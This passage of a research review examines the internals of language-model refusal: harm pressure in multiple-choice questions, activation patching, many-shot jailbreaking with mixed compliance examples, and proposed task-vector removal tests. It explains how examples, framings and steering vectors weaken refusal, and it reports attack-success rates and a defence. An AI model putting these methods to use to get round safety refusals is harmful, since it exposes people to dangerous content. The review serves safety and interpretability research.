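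In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found an influence in the opposite direction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-option questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku still chose an option, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

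The model still represented which answer was correct. In 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The disturbance was in the attention heads that select an answer. These heads attend most to earlier tokens whose keys match the current token's query. Normally, a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer matches the key feature for a correct answer, so the head attends to the right option and copies its letter to the current token.

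After the statement of harmful intent, a second interaction interfered with the first. A query feature that the researchers named "refuse and redirect" is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selection heads, this feature interacts negatively with key features for harm, which lowers attention to tokens where those features are active. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The two options therefore received similar attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more.

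Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The role of the harm features is less clear. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the correct answer, while strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may span many features and layers, but they present the work as preliminary.

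Haiku's behaviour suggests that a multiple-choice format does not always keep refusal from engaging. A refusal feature was active in this format and changed the answer, although the model did not openly refuse. Llama showed no sign of this, since it answered the questions it usually refused in open form about as accurately as the others. The two models differ in many ways, and Haiku's prompts stated a harmful purpose, while the WMDP questions only ask for facts. Stating a harmful purpose explicitly may produce a refusal signal strong enough to persist in the multiple-choice format.

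The two studies suggest that answering and refusing can influence each other, but the evidence is stronger for the effect of refusing on answering. In Haiku, changing one refusal feature restored nearly all the correct answers, whereas in Llama, removing the heads that favour letters restored very little refusal.

### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B harmless questions with two options and told it either to answer with a letter or to refuse. When the model refused, a simple probe could still read the correct answer perfectly from its activations.

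They then copied activations between matched runs. Copying the last token's state from an answering run into a refusing run, at layer 22 or 26, made the model write the correct answer every time, though half of the outputs still contained refusal wording. Copying only that token's state in the other direction reduced the rate of correct answers to between 0% and 50%, depending on the layer, but never produced a refusal. Copying the last three token positions at layer 16 made the model refuse in 84% of cases. They conclude that releasing an answer can take a more local change than restoring a refusal.

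They also compared the scores of the two letters after each edit. The correct letter scored higher in every case after they copied from an answering run, but in only half of cases after they copied from a refusing run. They interpret the 50% as a failure to restore suppression. However, the correct letter also scored higher in half of the refusing runs themselves, so the edit reproduced the state it copied in this respect. The text that the model wrote is better evidence than this comparison.

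Even there, the length of the output may explain part of the asymmetry. A letter is complete after one token, but a refusal can take several, and the prompt still tells the model to answer while it generates the rest. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the instruction to refuse with one to give the wrong letter, and a change at the last token then switched Qwen's answer in both directions. They interpret this as evidence that the asymmetry is specific to refusal, but it is also consistent with an effect of output length, since both answers were one token long. In another control, where the answers were whole sentences, restoring the correct sentence exactly was harder than the reverse change.

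Wider edits did not always restore refusals. Copying four positions at layer 16 restored none, and the researchers do not explain why. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, copying one position did not change what the model wrote in either direction. Changing single heads did not restore refusal in any model they tested, unlike swapping three heads under roleplay in Llama.

The models in this study refused because the prompt told them to, so safety refusals may work differently. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for harmful prompts, but only in a selected set of cases. If the result carries over to safety refusals, it offers a simple reason why multiple-choice formats favour answering. The model needs to commit to an answer at only one position, and a one-letter output ends before a late refusal, like Haiku's response to the disguised bomb request, could develop.

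### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

Developers and researchers use benchmarks such as WMDP as evidence about whether a model is safe to release. A high score shows that the model can pick out hazardous facts, but not whether it would explain them to someone who asked, and Llama's results show that the two can differ widely. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but selects the wrong option, as Haiku did when the user stated a harmful purpose.

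Models almost never refuse in this format, which is equally poor evidence that their safeguards are weak. A prompt that allows only a letter as the answer gives the model no accepted way to decline, and a letter is seldom dangerous. Finding out whether the model would withhold the same information in open conversation requires a separate test.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores together with results from open questions. They also suggest measuring the average difference between the two formats in cosine similarity with the refusal direction, but they do not consider this measure ready for use yet. It could change even if refusal did not, so the difference in refusal rates is easier to interpret, as long as the questions and other instructions stay the same.

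Open refusal rates are also hard to interpret. Llama refused only about a tenth of the open WMDP questions, but many of those it answered may have been reasonable to answer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal rates rank leading models wrongly on prompts about biological research, where many requests are legitimate. An evaluation therefore has to establish what the model knows, which requests it should refuse, and whether it refuses them in the forms users write. For biosecurity, *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tests whether models refuse direct, educational, roleplay and disguised requests.

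## Repeated examples of compliance in the prompt

Researchers first found task vectors and function vectors in models given prompts made of worked examples. A prompt can also contain worked examples of compliance, which are earlier exchanges where an assistant answers whatever the user asks. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker puts many such exchanges, with harmful content, before a harmful request, and the attack tends to work better with more of them.

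The examples could teach the model a task (such as answering every request), establish a persona, or set up a surface pattern for the model to continue. Harmless examples help distinguish these explanations. If the model is learning to answer every request, examples of an assistant answering gardening questions should weaken refusal, because they also show compliance. If the model is inferring a persona, the same examples might strengthen refusal, because a well-behaved assistant also answers such questions.

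### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave models mixtures of the two kinds of example, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. They used an automatic classifier to identify refusals and counted every other response as compliance. Without examples, compliance ranged from 10.3% in GPT-OSS to 33.8% in Llama.

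They first kept the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that was harmful. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, this share significantly affected compliance at every total, and compliance generally rose with it. This is evidence against the models learning to answer everything, since the share would then make no difference. GPT-OSS hardly responded to the examples. When the harmless examples were close rewrites of the harmful ones, its compliance did not vary significantly with the share at any total.

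Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples (H) fixed, added harmless ones (B), and fitted the formula

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

A negative β₂ means harmless examples strengthen refusal. The last column of the table gives 32^β₂, the factor by which the odds of compliance change when B goes from 0 to 31.

| Model | β₂ | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
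| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |
| OLMo after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | × 1.38 |
| OLMo after preference training | −0.011 (not significant) | × 0.96 |

Harmless examples made the early version of OLMo more likely to answer harmful requests, somewhat as if it were learning to answer everything. This effect disappeared after preference training. In the finished model, only harmful examples made such answers more likely, which suggests it was learning more narrowly to answer harmful requests.

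Llama provides the clearest evidence against the idea that repeated examples of compliance teach a model to comply in general. Dai and Patel gave it 64 examples of an assistant complying, a quarter of them harmful, and it complied 10.5 percentage points less often than it did with no examples.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. A simpler explanation is that harmless examples compete with harmful ones for attention, but that could only make the harmful examples less effective. It could not push compliance below its level with no examples at all. The harmless examples must therefore strengthen refusal in some other way, either through a persona or by making the prompt look more like an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

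To compare compliance with surface copying, Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same neutral label. Llama copied this label in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had picked up the format of the examples without their compliance. Detecting refusal from the first token, as Epifantsev and colleagues did with "I", would miss refusals that open with copied words. Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused. Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides the format learned from the examples, but their data show only that refusal and format copying rarely occur together.

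### A drift that grows with the number of examples

Dai and Patel measured only what the models wrote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found the two directions along which final-token activations varied most across a set of harmful and harmless prompts without examples. They then tracked a fixed harmful request along these directions as they placed 1 to 16 harmful examples before it.

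With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, they moved steadily towards those for harmless prompts, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side.

This drift could reflect a weaker harm signal, but a weaker refusal signal is at least as likely, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of a prompt group by whether the model refuses. Chen and colleagues plotted only harmful examples, so part of the drift could come from adding text of any kind. Harmless examples would be a good comparison in Llama, where they can strengthen refusal. If they moved the activations in the same direction, the drift could not be making the model comply.

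Activations on the harmless side do not guarantee compliance either. Sixteen examples were enough to move Qwen's activations across, but with 32 it still gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the requests. Chen and colleagues report two different rates for 32 examples, 22.0% and 39.5%.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which reading N harmful examples has about the same effect as training on them:

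change in z ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇z · ∇Lᵢ

Here z is the activation for the request, Lᵢ measures how badly the model predicts the answer in example i, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and η is the size of the training step. The derivation is circular, because it defines the activation with examples as the activation after such a step. The formula also does not explain why the drift grows, because it averages over the examples. If they are similar, 16 of them should move the activation about as far as one does, unless η grows with N for some other reason.

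The researchers used the same idea to defend against these attacks, adding one fixed safety demonstration (a harmful request and a refusal) after the user's request. On HarmBench, this reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama and from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older commercial models, already resisted about 90% of the attacks, and the defence cut the success rate to below 5% in both. Mistaken refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than two percentage points in Llama and Qwen.

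Chen and colleagues say the demonstration moves the activation at the request back towards refusal. That cannot happen in these models, because the demonstration comes after the request. It must work at later positions, perhaps by giving the model a refusal to imitate just before it answers. The demonstration's position mattered a great deal. In Llama, the attack still succeeded 58.0% of the time with the demonstration at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with it in the middle. The final position was the closest to the answer and the only one after the request, so the test cannot show which made the difference. The researchers also did not report whether the defence reversed the drift.

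### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a more precise account of why examples add up. They describe a model as having degrees of belief in latent concepts, such as a persona, that determine how it behaves. If c is the concept that the examples x illustrate and c′ is its absence, Bayes' rule gives

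log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how strongly the model favours c before it reads any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering shifts the prior, while examples add evidence at a diminishing rate. For N examples and a steering vector of strength m, this becomes

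log odds of c = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log odds without examples or steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly additional examples lose value.

As an invented example, suppose that c is "comply with harmful requests" and that a model starts with b = −4, which corresponds to a 1.8% chance of complying. If γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, then N examples contribute 0.5√N.

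| Harmful examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 64 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 144 | 6 | +2 | 88.1% |

The evidence overcomes the prior when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α)) = (4 / 0.5)² = 64

This threshold rises to 100 examples when steering lowers the log odds by 1, and falls to 36 when steering raises them by 1. A modest change in the prior can therefore greatly affect how many examples it takes to change the model's behaviour.

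The formula fitted the models' behaviour closely. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as a narcissist, and steered it with vectors of different strengths. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98. However, the study did not test refusals of harmful requests, and saying "yes" to a narcissistic statement is very different from giving dangerous instructions.

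Dai and Patel's results only partly fit the simplest version of this account. If the model is choosing between "answer everything" and "answer only harmless requests", a harmless exchange is equally likely under both and so provides no evidence for either, which matches the results for the finished OLMo. For harmless examples to strengthen refusal, as they do in Llama and Gemma, the model must also have some further concept that they support, such as a responsible assistant.

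The formula also depends on the number of examples but does not account for their order. Dai and Patel found that reordering the same 64 examples changed compliance by about 13 points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. Examples near the final request generally had the most influence.

It is also unclear whether examples and steering change the same internal state. If they did, a steering vector computed from prompts with several examples should work at least as well as one computed from a single question. Bigelow and colleagues found that the vector from several examples worked less well when they scaled both to the same length, and they could not explain why.

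### Copying false examples

The best-known evidence that attention heads copy earlier answers comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), a study of false answers to harmless questions. They gave models text-classification examples in which every text in a given category had the same wrong label, then used the logit lens to read the models' predictions after each layer.

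In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, which in GPT-J happened between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. With wrong labels, GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was usually more accurate than its final answer. Halawi and colleagues traced part of this loss to late attention heads that attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and raise the scores of those labels. Removing five such heads narrowed the gap in accuracy between right and wrong labels by 38.9% on average across 14 datasets.

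If examples of harmful compliance worked the same way, the model would prepare a refusal in its middle layers and late heads would replace it with a copied answer, which would be late blocking rather than a bypass.

Later work mostly supports the timing. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to infer a rule from examples, one of which followed a different rule. Probes could decode both rules from the early and middle layers, but the models became confident in a prediction only in late layers. The researchers found that some late heads reduced support for the correct rule and some earlier heads were oversensitive to examples in certain positions. Masking a few of these heads improved accuracy by more than 10%. *When Context Misleads* (2026) also reports a late effect in Qwen3-4B, but attributes it to MLP neurons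 in layers 33 to 35. In GPT-J, by contrast, removing the late MLPs had made little difference.

There is less support for the idea that the heads copy a particular token. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, labelled classification examples with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models gave these words 42–67% of the probability and the right answer less than 0.2%, even though there was no single label to copy. Liu concludes that the models choose from the set of labels they have seen, and argues that this contradicts Bayesian accounts because varied nonsense labels should give a model no information. But a Bayesian learner could reasonably expect the next label to be nonsense too.

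Liu also gave all the examples the same wrong label and reports that the right answer appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and then disappeared. This supports a late override less than it seems to, because the test used only items whose right answer was "dog", and a lens that favoured "dog" for every item would produce the same result. The patching evidence is stronger. In Pythia 1B, copying attention outputs at three layers from a run with correct labels recovered 98.4% of the lost probability. The most important of the three was layer 7 of 16, which is not late in the network.

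Late heads can also carry an operation. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models example sums whose answers were all one too high. The models learned to add the extra one, even when the required answer had not appeared in the examples. In Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads with those from a run with ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

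### Whether a function vector is at work

A function vector could explain the results on compliant examples, but these studies do not show that one does. To show this, a researcher would have to take a vector from the attention heads that carry the demonstrated behaviour and show that it produces compliance in a prompt without examples. Dai and Patel did not measure activations, Chen and colleagues did not intervene on them, and Bigelow and colleagues steered with differences in mean activations, which need not come from those heads.

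Yin and Steinhardt, as well as Davidson and colleagues, traced learning from examples largely to a small set of attention heads. This gives some reason to expect a function vector when a prompt repeats examples of compliance. But both studies used tasks with short answers, and most harmful requests call for longer ones.

It is also unclear what such a vector would represent. Harmless and harmful exchanges both demonstrate answering the user, so a vector for that task alone should weaken refusal whichever kind the prompt contains. Among the versions tested, only the early OLMo clearly behaved this way. In Llama and Gemma, the state that the examples create must depend on whether the demonstrated requests were harmful. That state could equally well be a function vector for a narrower task or a persona direction. Either could produce the drift that Chen and colleagues observed, but so could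 a refusal signal that weakened without a task representation causing it.

The heads that Ye and colleagues found suggest another possibility, that the model prepares its usual response and a demonstrated operation then changes it. In the case of refusal, a task representation would override the refusal after it has formed. In Llama 2 7B, the heads that carry out the demonstrated operation, adding one, are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified are all before layer 20. A search confined to the usual function-vector heads could therefore miss a task representation of this kind.

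## What would test the claim directly

To show that a task representation makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the refusals come back. Most studies have measured or changed something else. In the table, an intervention on the task side changes the internal effect of a task or framing, rather than the refusal direction.

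| Study | Task representation extracted | Harm at the request | Refusal where the answer begins | Intervention on the task side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Function vectors from harmless examples | No | No | Added the vectors, for harmless tasks only |
| Arditi and colleagues | None | No | Yes | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| Maskey and colleagues | Clusters and probes, but no vector | No | Yes | None |
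| Chowdhury and colleagues | Average effect of each part of a framing, from harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Steered against the parts and swapped component outputs |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | Attention heads that favour answer letters | No | Yes | Removed the heads |
| Zhong and Li | "Compliant persona" vector from instructions | No | Only in the written answers | Added the vector, then removed it |
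| Lu and colleagues | Axis from other characters to the usual assistant, from ordinary questions | No | Only in the written answers | Steered towards the assistant |
| *Steering Externalities* | Vector for JSON output, from harmless prompts | Only for the prompt as a whole | Probabilities of the first few tokens | Added the vector |

No published study appears to have extracted a function vector from harmless examples, removed it from framed harmful requests, and measured whether refusal returned.

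*Steering Externalities* comes close to a direct test. Its JSON vector is the average difference between activations at the last token of harmless prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. Steering set each activation's projection onto this vector to the average for prompts with the instruction. The share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B, from 63% to 69% in Llama 3 8B and from 69% to 81% in Gemma 7B, so the vector did encode the format. Steering also weakened refusal, so adding a representation of an output format can be enough to make a model more compliant. The researchers did not remove the vector from activations on harmful prompts with a JSON instruction, so they did not test whether it causes the loss of refusal on those prompts.

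Lu and colleagues steered against a role that the prompt had set up, but their axis does not represent any particular task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecCloak* that they changed whether models refused code-generation requests by editing activations along the directions that separate requests with different framings.

### Removing the task from a framed request

A direct test would start with framed requests that an open model answers but would refuse without the framing. Researchers would remove the task representation and count how many of the requests the model then refuses. Restoring refusal is a better test than weakening it, because even steering in a random direction can weaken it. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that such steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

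The task representation should come from harmless inputs. For a task taught through examples, Todd and colleagues' method provides a function vector. Most framings give instructions instead, which seem to engage different attention heads, so a difference in means may suit them better:

v = mean activation on harmless requests with the framing − mean activation on the same requests without it

If the model answers both sets, this difference should contain little related to refusal. The vectors Chowdhury and colleagues built from harmful requests lacked this advantage.

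Since function vectors fail in many models, the researchers would first have to check on new harmless inputs that v controls the task. If it does not, the test provides no evidence about refusal.

To remove the task from an activation x, the researchers could use the JSON intervention in reverse:

x ← x + (b − x · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is v divided by its length, and b is the average projection on v̂ for prompts without the framing. The edit returns the projection to that average, which need not be zero. The researchers would apply it at every token position and in every layer from a chosen one onwards, because otherwise later attention heads could copy the task information back from positions that still contained it.

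Researchers would then judge the whole answer, because a refusal may not begin with the usual words, and a model may start to comply and then stop. They would also measure activations along the harmfulness direction at the request and along the refusal direction at the start-of-answer tokens, before and after the edit. The answers would show whether refusal returned, and the measurements would help explain why.

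### A toy example

The layer at which removal works can help tell competition from weakened transfer. Suppose that a model refuses whenever

refusal strength − task strength > 1

A request without a framing has a refusal strength of 2 and a task strength of 0. The difference is 2, so the model refuses. In the table, "late" means the task is removed after the refusal signal has formed, and "early" means it is removed before information about harm has reached the start of the answer.

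| What the framing does | Refusal strength | Task strength | Difference | After late removal | After early removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2 | 3 | −1, answers | 2, refuses | 2, refuses |
| Weakened transfer, caused by the task | 0.3 | 3 | −2.7, answers | 0.3, answers | 2, refuses |
| Weakened transfer, caused by the framing's tone | 0.3 | 3 | −2.7, answers | 0.3, answers | 0.3, answers |

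If the task competes with the refusal signal, the signal stays intact, so removing the task late is enough to restore refusal. If the task instead weakens the transfer, only 15% of the refusal signal forms. Removing the task late then leaves the signal at 0.3, below the threshold, but removing it early lets the full signal form. If the tone of the framing is responsible, removing the task early or late doesn't restore refusal.

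Real models do not follow such a simple rule, but the example shows how the test could mislead. Suppose v captures only 60% of the task representation. Under competition, removing it leaves a task strength of 1.2 and a difference of 0.8, so the model still answers. The researchers would have to remove more than two-thirds of the task representation to see refusal. A failure to restore refusal therefore counts against competition only if the model has largely stopped performing the task.

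The test can also give a false positive. Suppose late removal subtracts a vector of length 10 whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.18, the value Zhong and Li measured for their persona vector in Llama. Subtracting this vector adds 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 to the refusal strength. Under weakened transfer, the strength rises from 0.3 to 2.1 and the model refuses. The researchers would wrongly infer competition, even though refusal returned because the subtraction itself increased the refusal strength.

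They could guard against this by first taking the overlap out of the task vector:

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction with length 1. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* applied this correction to vectors for other traits and found that it consistently reduced their effect on the success of attacks. However, a task might really suppress refusal by writing against the refusal direction, and the correction would then remove the very effect under study. It makes sense to run the test with both vectors. If refusal returns with v′, direct addition along r̂ cannot be the reason. If it returns only with v, the result is ambiguous.

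If the researchers removed the task representation after the refusal signal had formed but before late blocking occurred, refusal would return, just as it does under competition. To distinguish late blocking from competition, they would also have to track the refusal signal through the layers of the framed run without any edit.

### What to compare the removal with

Any large change to a model's activations might alter its answer, so the researchers would need to repeat the test by adding random vectors as long as the change made by removing the task representation. Removing a random direction, the control that Zhong and Li used, is a less fair test because it barely changes the activation. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically contains about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of an activation's length.

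The test needs more than one random vector, because some random changes have large effects. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of a random group of attention heads in layer 12 of Llama, compliance with harmful requests rose by 21.9 percentage points in a sample of 32. A vector's length is also an imperfect measure of its strength. Cheng and colleagues could set 85–96% of the entries in their refusal vectors to zero and keep most of the effect. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) treats a comparison with another method as unconvincing if that method is run at a default strength that hasn't been matched. Researchers could match the edits both by length and by how much they change the model's answers to harmless questions.

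Vectors for other tasks are a harder comparison than random ones, because the model uses what they represent. If removing a translation vector from a roleplay prompt restored refusal as much as removing the roleplay vector did, the effect would not be specific to roleplay. Some vectors overlap with the refusal direction more than others, so the comparison vectors should overlap with it about as much as the vector under test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that, in five of six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with its effect on attack success. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

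The researchers would also need to extract the vector from some wordings of a framing and test it on others. Chowdhury and colleagues found that wording alone could change the result when they swapped "carry out" and "analyse". If the vector worked only for the wording it came from, that would be better evidence for an effect of phrasing than for an effect of the task. Rewordings that keep the operation but change the tone or length would also help rule out tone and length as explanations.

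Finally, the same edit must not change how the model responds to harmless requests. The harmless versions should keep the topic, the framing and the kind of output, and the model should already answer them well without the edit. These conditions are hard to meet. In the roleplay framing that Chowdhury and colleagues used to study the three scenario heads, the judge marked 31.4% of Llama's answers to harmless requests as harmful before any intervention. The researchers could not tell whether the model had drifted into unsafe material, its answers were ambiguous, or the judge was wrong. If the model refuses such a request after the edit, the refusal is not clearly a mistake, so the comparison is much less useful.

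Even a vector that passes these checks may contain more than the task. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that the damage to safety comes from a component of the steering vector that contributes little to the intended behaviour. If the same is true of task vectors, removing one could stop the task through one component and restore refusal through another, even if the task component had no effect on refusal. The researchers could look for a part of the vector that still controls the task but doesn't affect refusal. If they found one, the task itself would probably not be the cause of the bypass.

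The bypass hypothesis would gain strong support if early removal restored refusal and late removal did not, and if the refusal signal at the start of the answer recovered while the harm signal at the request changed little. The control vectors would also have to restore far fewer refusals, and the model would have to keep answering harmless requests sensibly.

### Why probes and steering are not enough alone

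A model can contain information it does not use. Suppose one component of an activation tracks harm, another tracks refusal, and the later layers read only the second. A probe could use the first component to separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but changing that component would not change the answer. Unused information is common in a transformer because layers add to the residual stream and rarely remove information from it. A model may also detect violence or illegality in a text for a purpose other than refusal, such as predicting which words are likely to come next.

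Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Backfires* that harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable from Qwen3-4B's activations whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Yet it gave harmful answers more often when it reasoned, so the separability of the requests did not determine how it behaved.

The same caution applies to a probe that identifies the task from a framed prompt, since the model's answer may depend on other information.

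Steering tests what a model can use, but it can put the model in a state that no prompt produces. Activations from real prompts fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors, since the same weights generate all of them and many features tend to occur together. For example, Cheng and colleagues added their vector at equal strength to every token, but an ordinary harmful request is unlikely to produce such a uniform refusal signal. Later layers may therefore respond differently to the added vector than to a refusal signal the model produces itself.

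Removing a vector has the same problem. A prompt that contains a roleplay instruction, paired with activations that don't represent roleplay, is also a combination that did not occur in training. The model might refuse because the combination is unfamiliar. Copying activations from a real run avoids made-up values, but it still combines parts of two runs.

Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that the edited activations have lengths and projections within the range for real prompts. They can also vary the strength of the edit. Refusal that returns gradually as the task representation weakens, within the normal range, is better evidence than refusal that appears only after an extreme edit. Researchers can also run the reverse experiment by adding the same vector to bare requests at its natural strength, which should weaken refusal if the claim is right.

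### Larger models and models that reason

Nearly all the causal evidence about framings comes from models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. The most detailed experiments each used a single model of about 8 billion. Chowdhury and colleagues also saw their roleplay pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, but they did not intervene on that model or claim that it has counterparts to the smaller Llama's three scenario heads.

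Larger models have more layers and heads to divide a task among, and their developers may have used different refusal training. A frontier model might therefore have several refusal mechanisms where a small model has a single weak one, or it might form a stronger task representation because it understands instructions better. The first difference would make refusal harder to bypass and the second would make it easier, so nobody can predict the result for a frontier model from small models alone.

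The little evidence on model size shows it can matter. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, overlap with the refusal direction did not predict a steering vector's effect in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but it did in the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. For the same overlap, measured by cosine similarity, the effect also grew with model size. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But they did not scale the vectors to a common length, so the larger models may simply have received longer vectors.

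Models that reason before answering raise a different difficulty. Several studies included Qwen3, which can write out its reasoning, but Epifantsev and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues turned reasoning off, as did Chowdhury and colleagues in their main experiments. Yan and colleagues compared responses to harmful requests with reasoning on and off, using GPT-4.1 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

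| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Reasoning made all four models less safe on this test, though models with other safety training might use it to notice harm. It also changed where refusal appeared in Qwen3-4B's activations. With reasoning off, the model's chat template inserts an empty reasoning section, and activations there separated the requests the model refused from those it answered. With reasoning on, activations for the two groups overlapped across the reasoning tokens. Some attention heads attended to the empty section with reasoning off and to an earlier token with it on. An experiment that identifies the components behind refusal in one mode may therefore miss those behind it in the other.

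In a reasoning model, the start-of-answer tokens also lose their usual meaning because they come before the reasoning, which can run to hundreds of tokens. When Chowdhury and colleagues measured Qwen3 with reasoning on, their score described the model's state before it had reasoned. The refusal signal could still strengthen or fade after that point. Yin and colleagues observed it fading near the end of the reasoning in poorly aligned models.

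For a model that reasons before answering, removing a task only at the start would not be a fair test, since the model could reread the framing and rebuild the task as it reasoned. The edit would have to continue through the reasoning, but it would then also change the text that the model goes on to read. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which reports that reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal, uses a design that could separate the effect of the edit itself from the effect of the changed text. It compares steering with the model's original reasoning left in place, with new reasoning written under steering, and with no reasoning. If removing a task restored refusal only when the model wrote new reasoning, the task would be acting through that reasoning. If refusal returned with the original reasoning in place, the task would be acting more directly on the answer.
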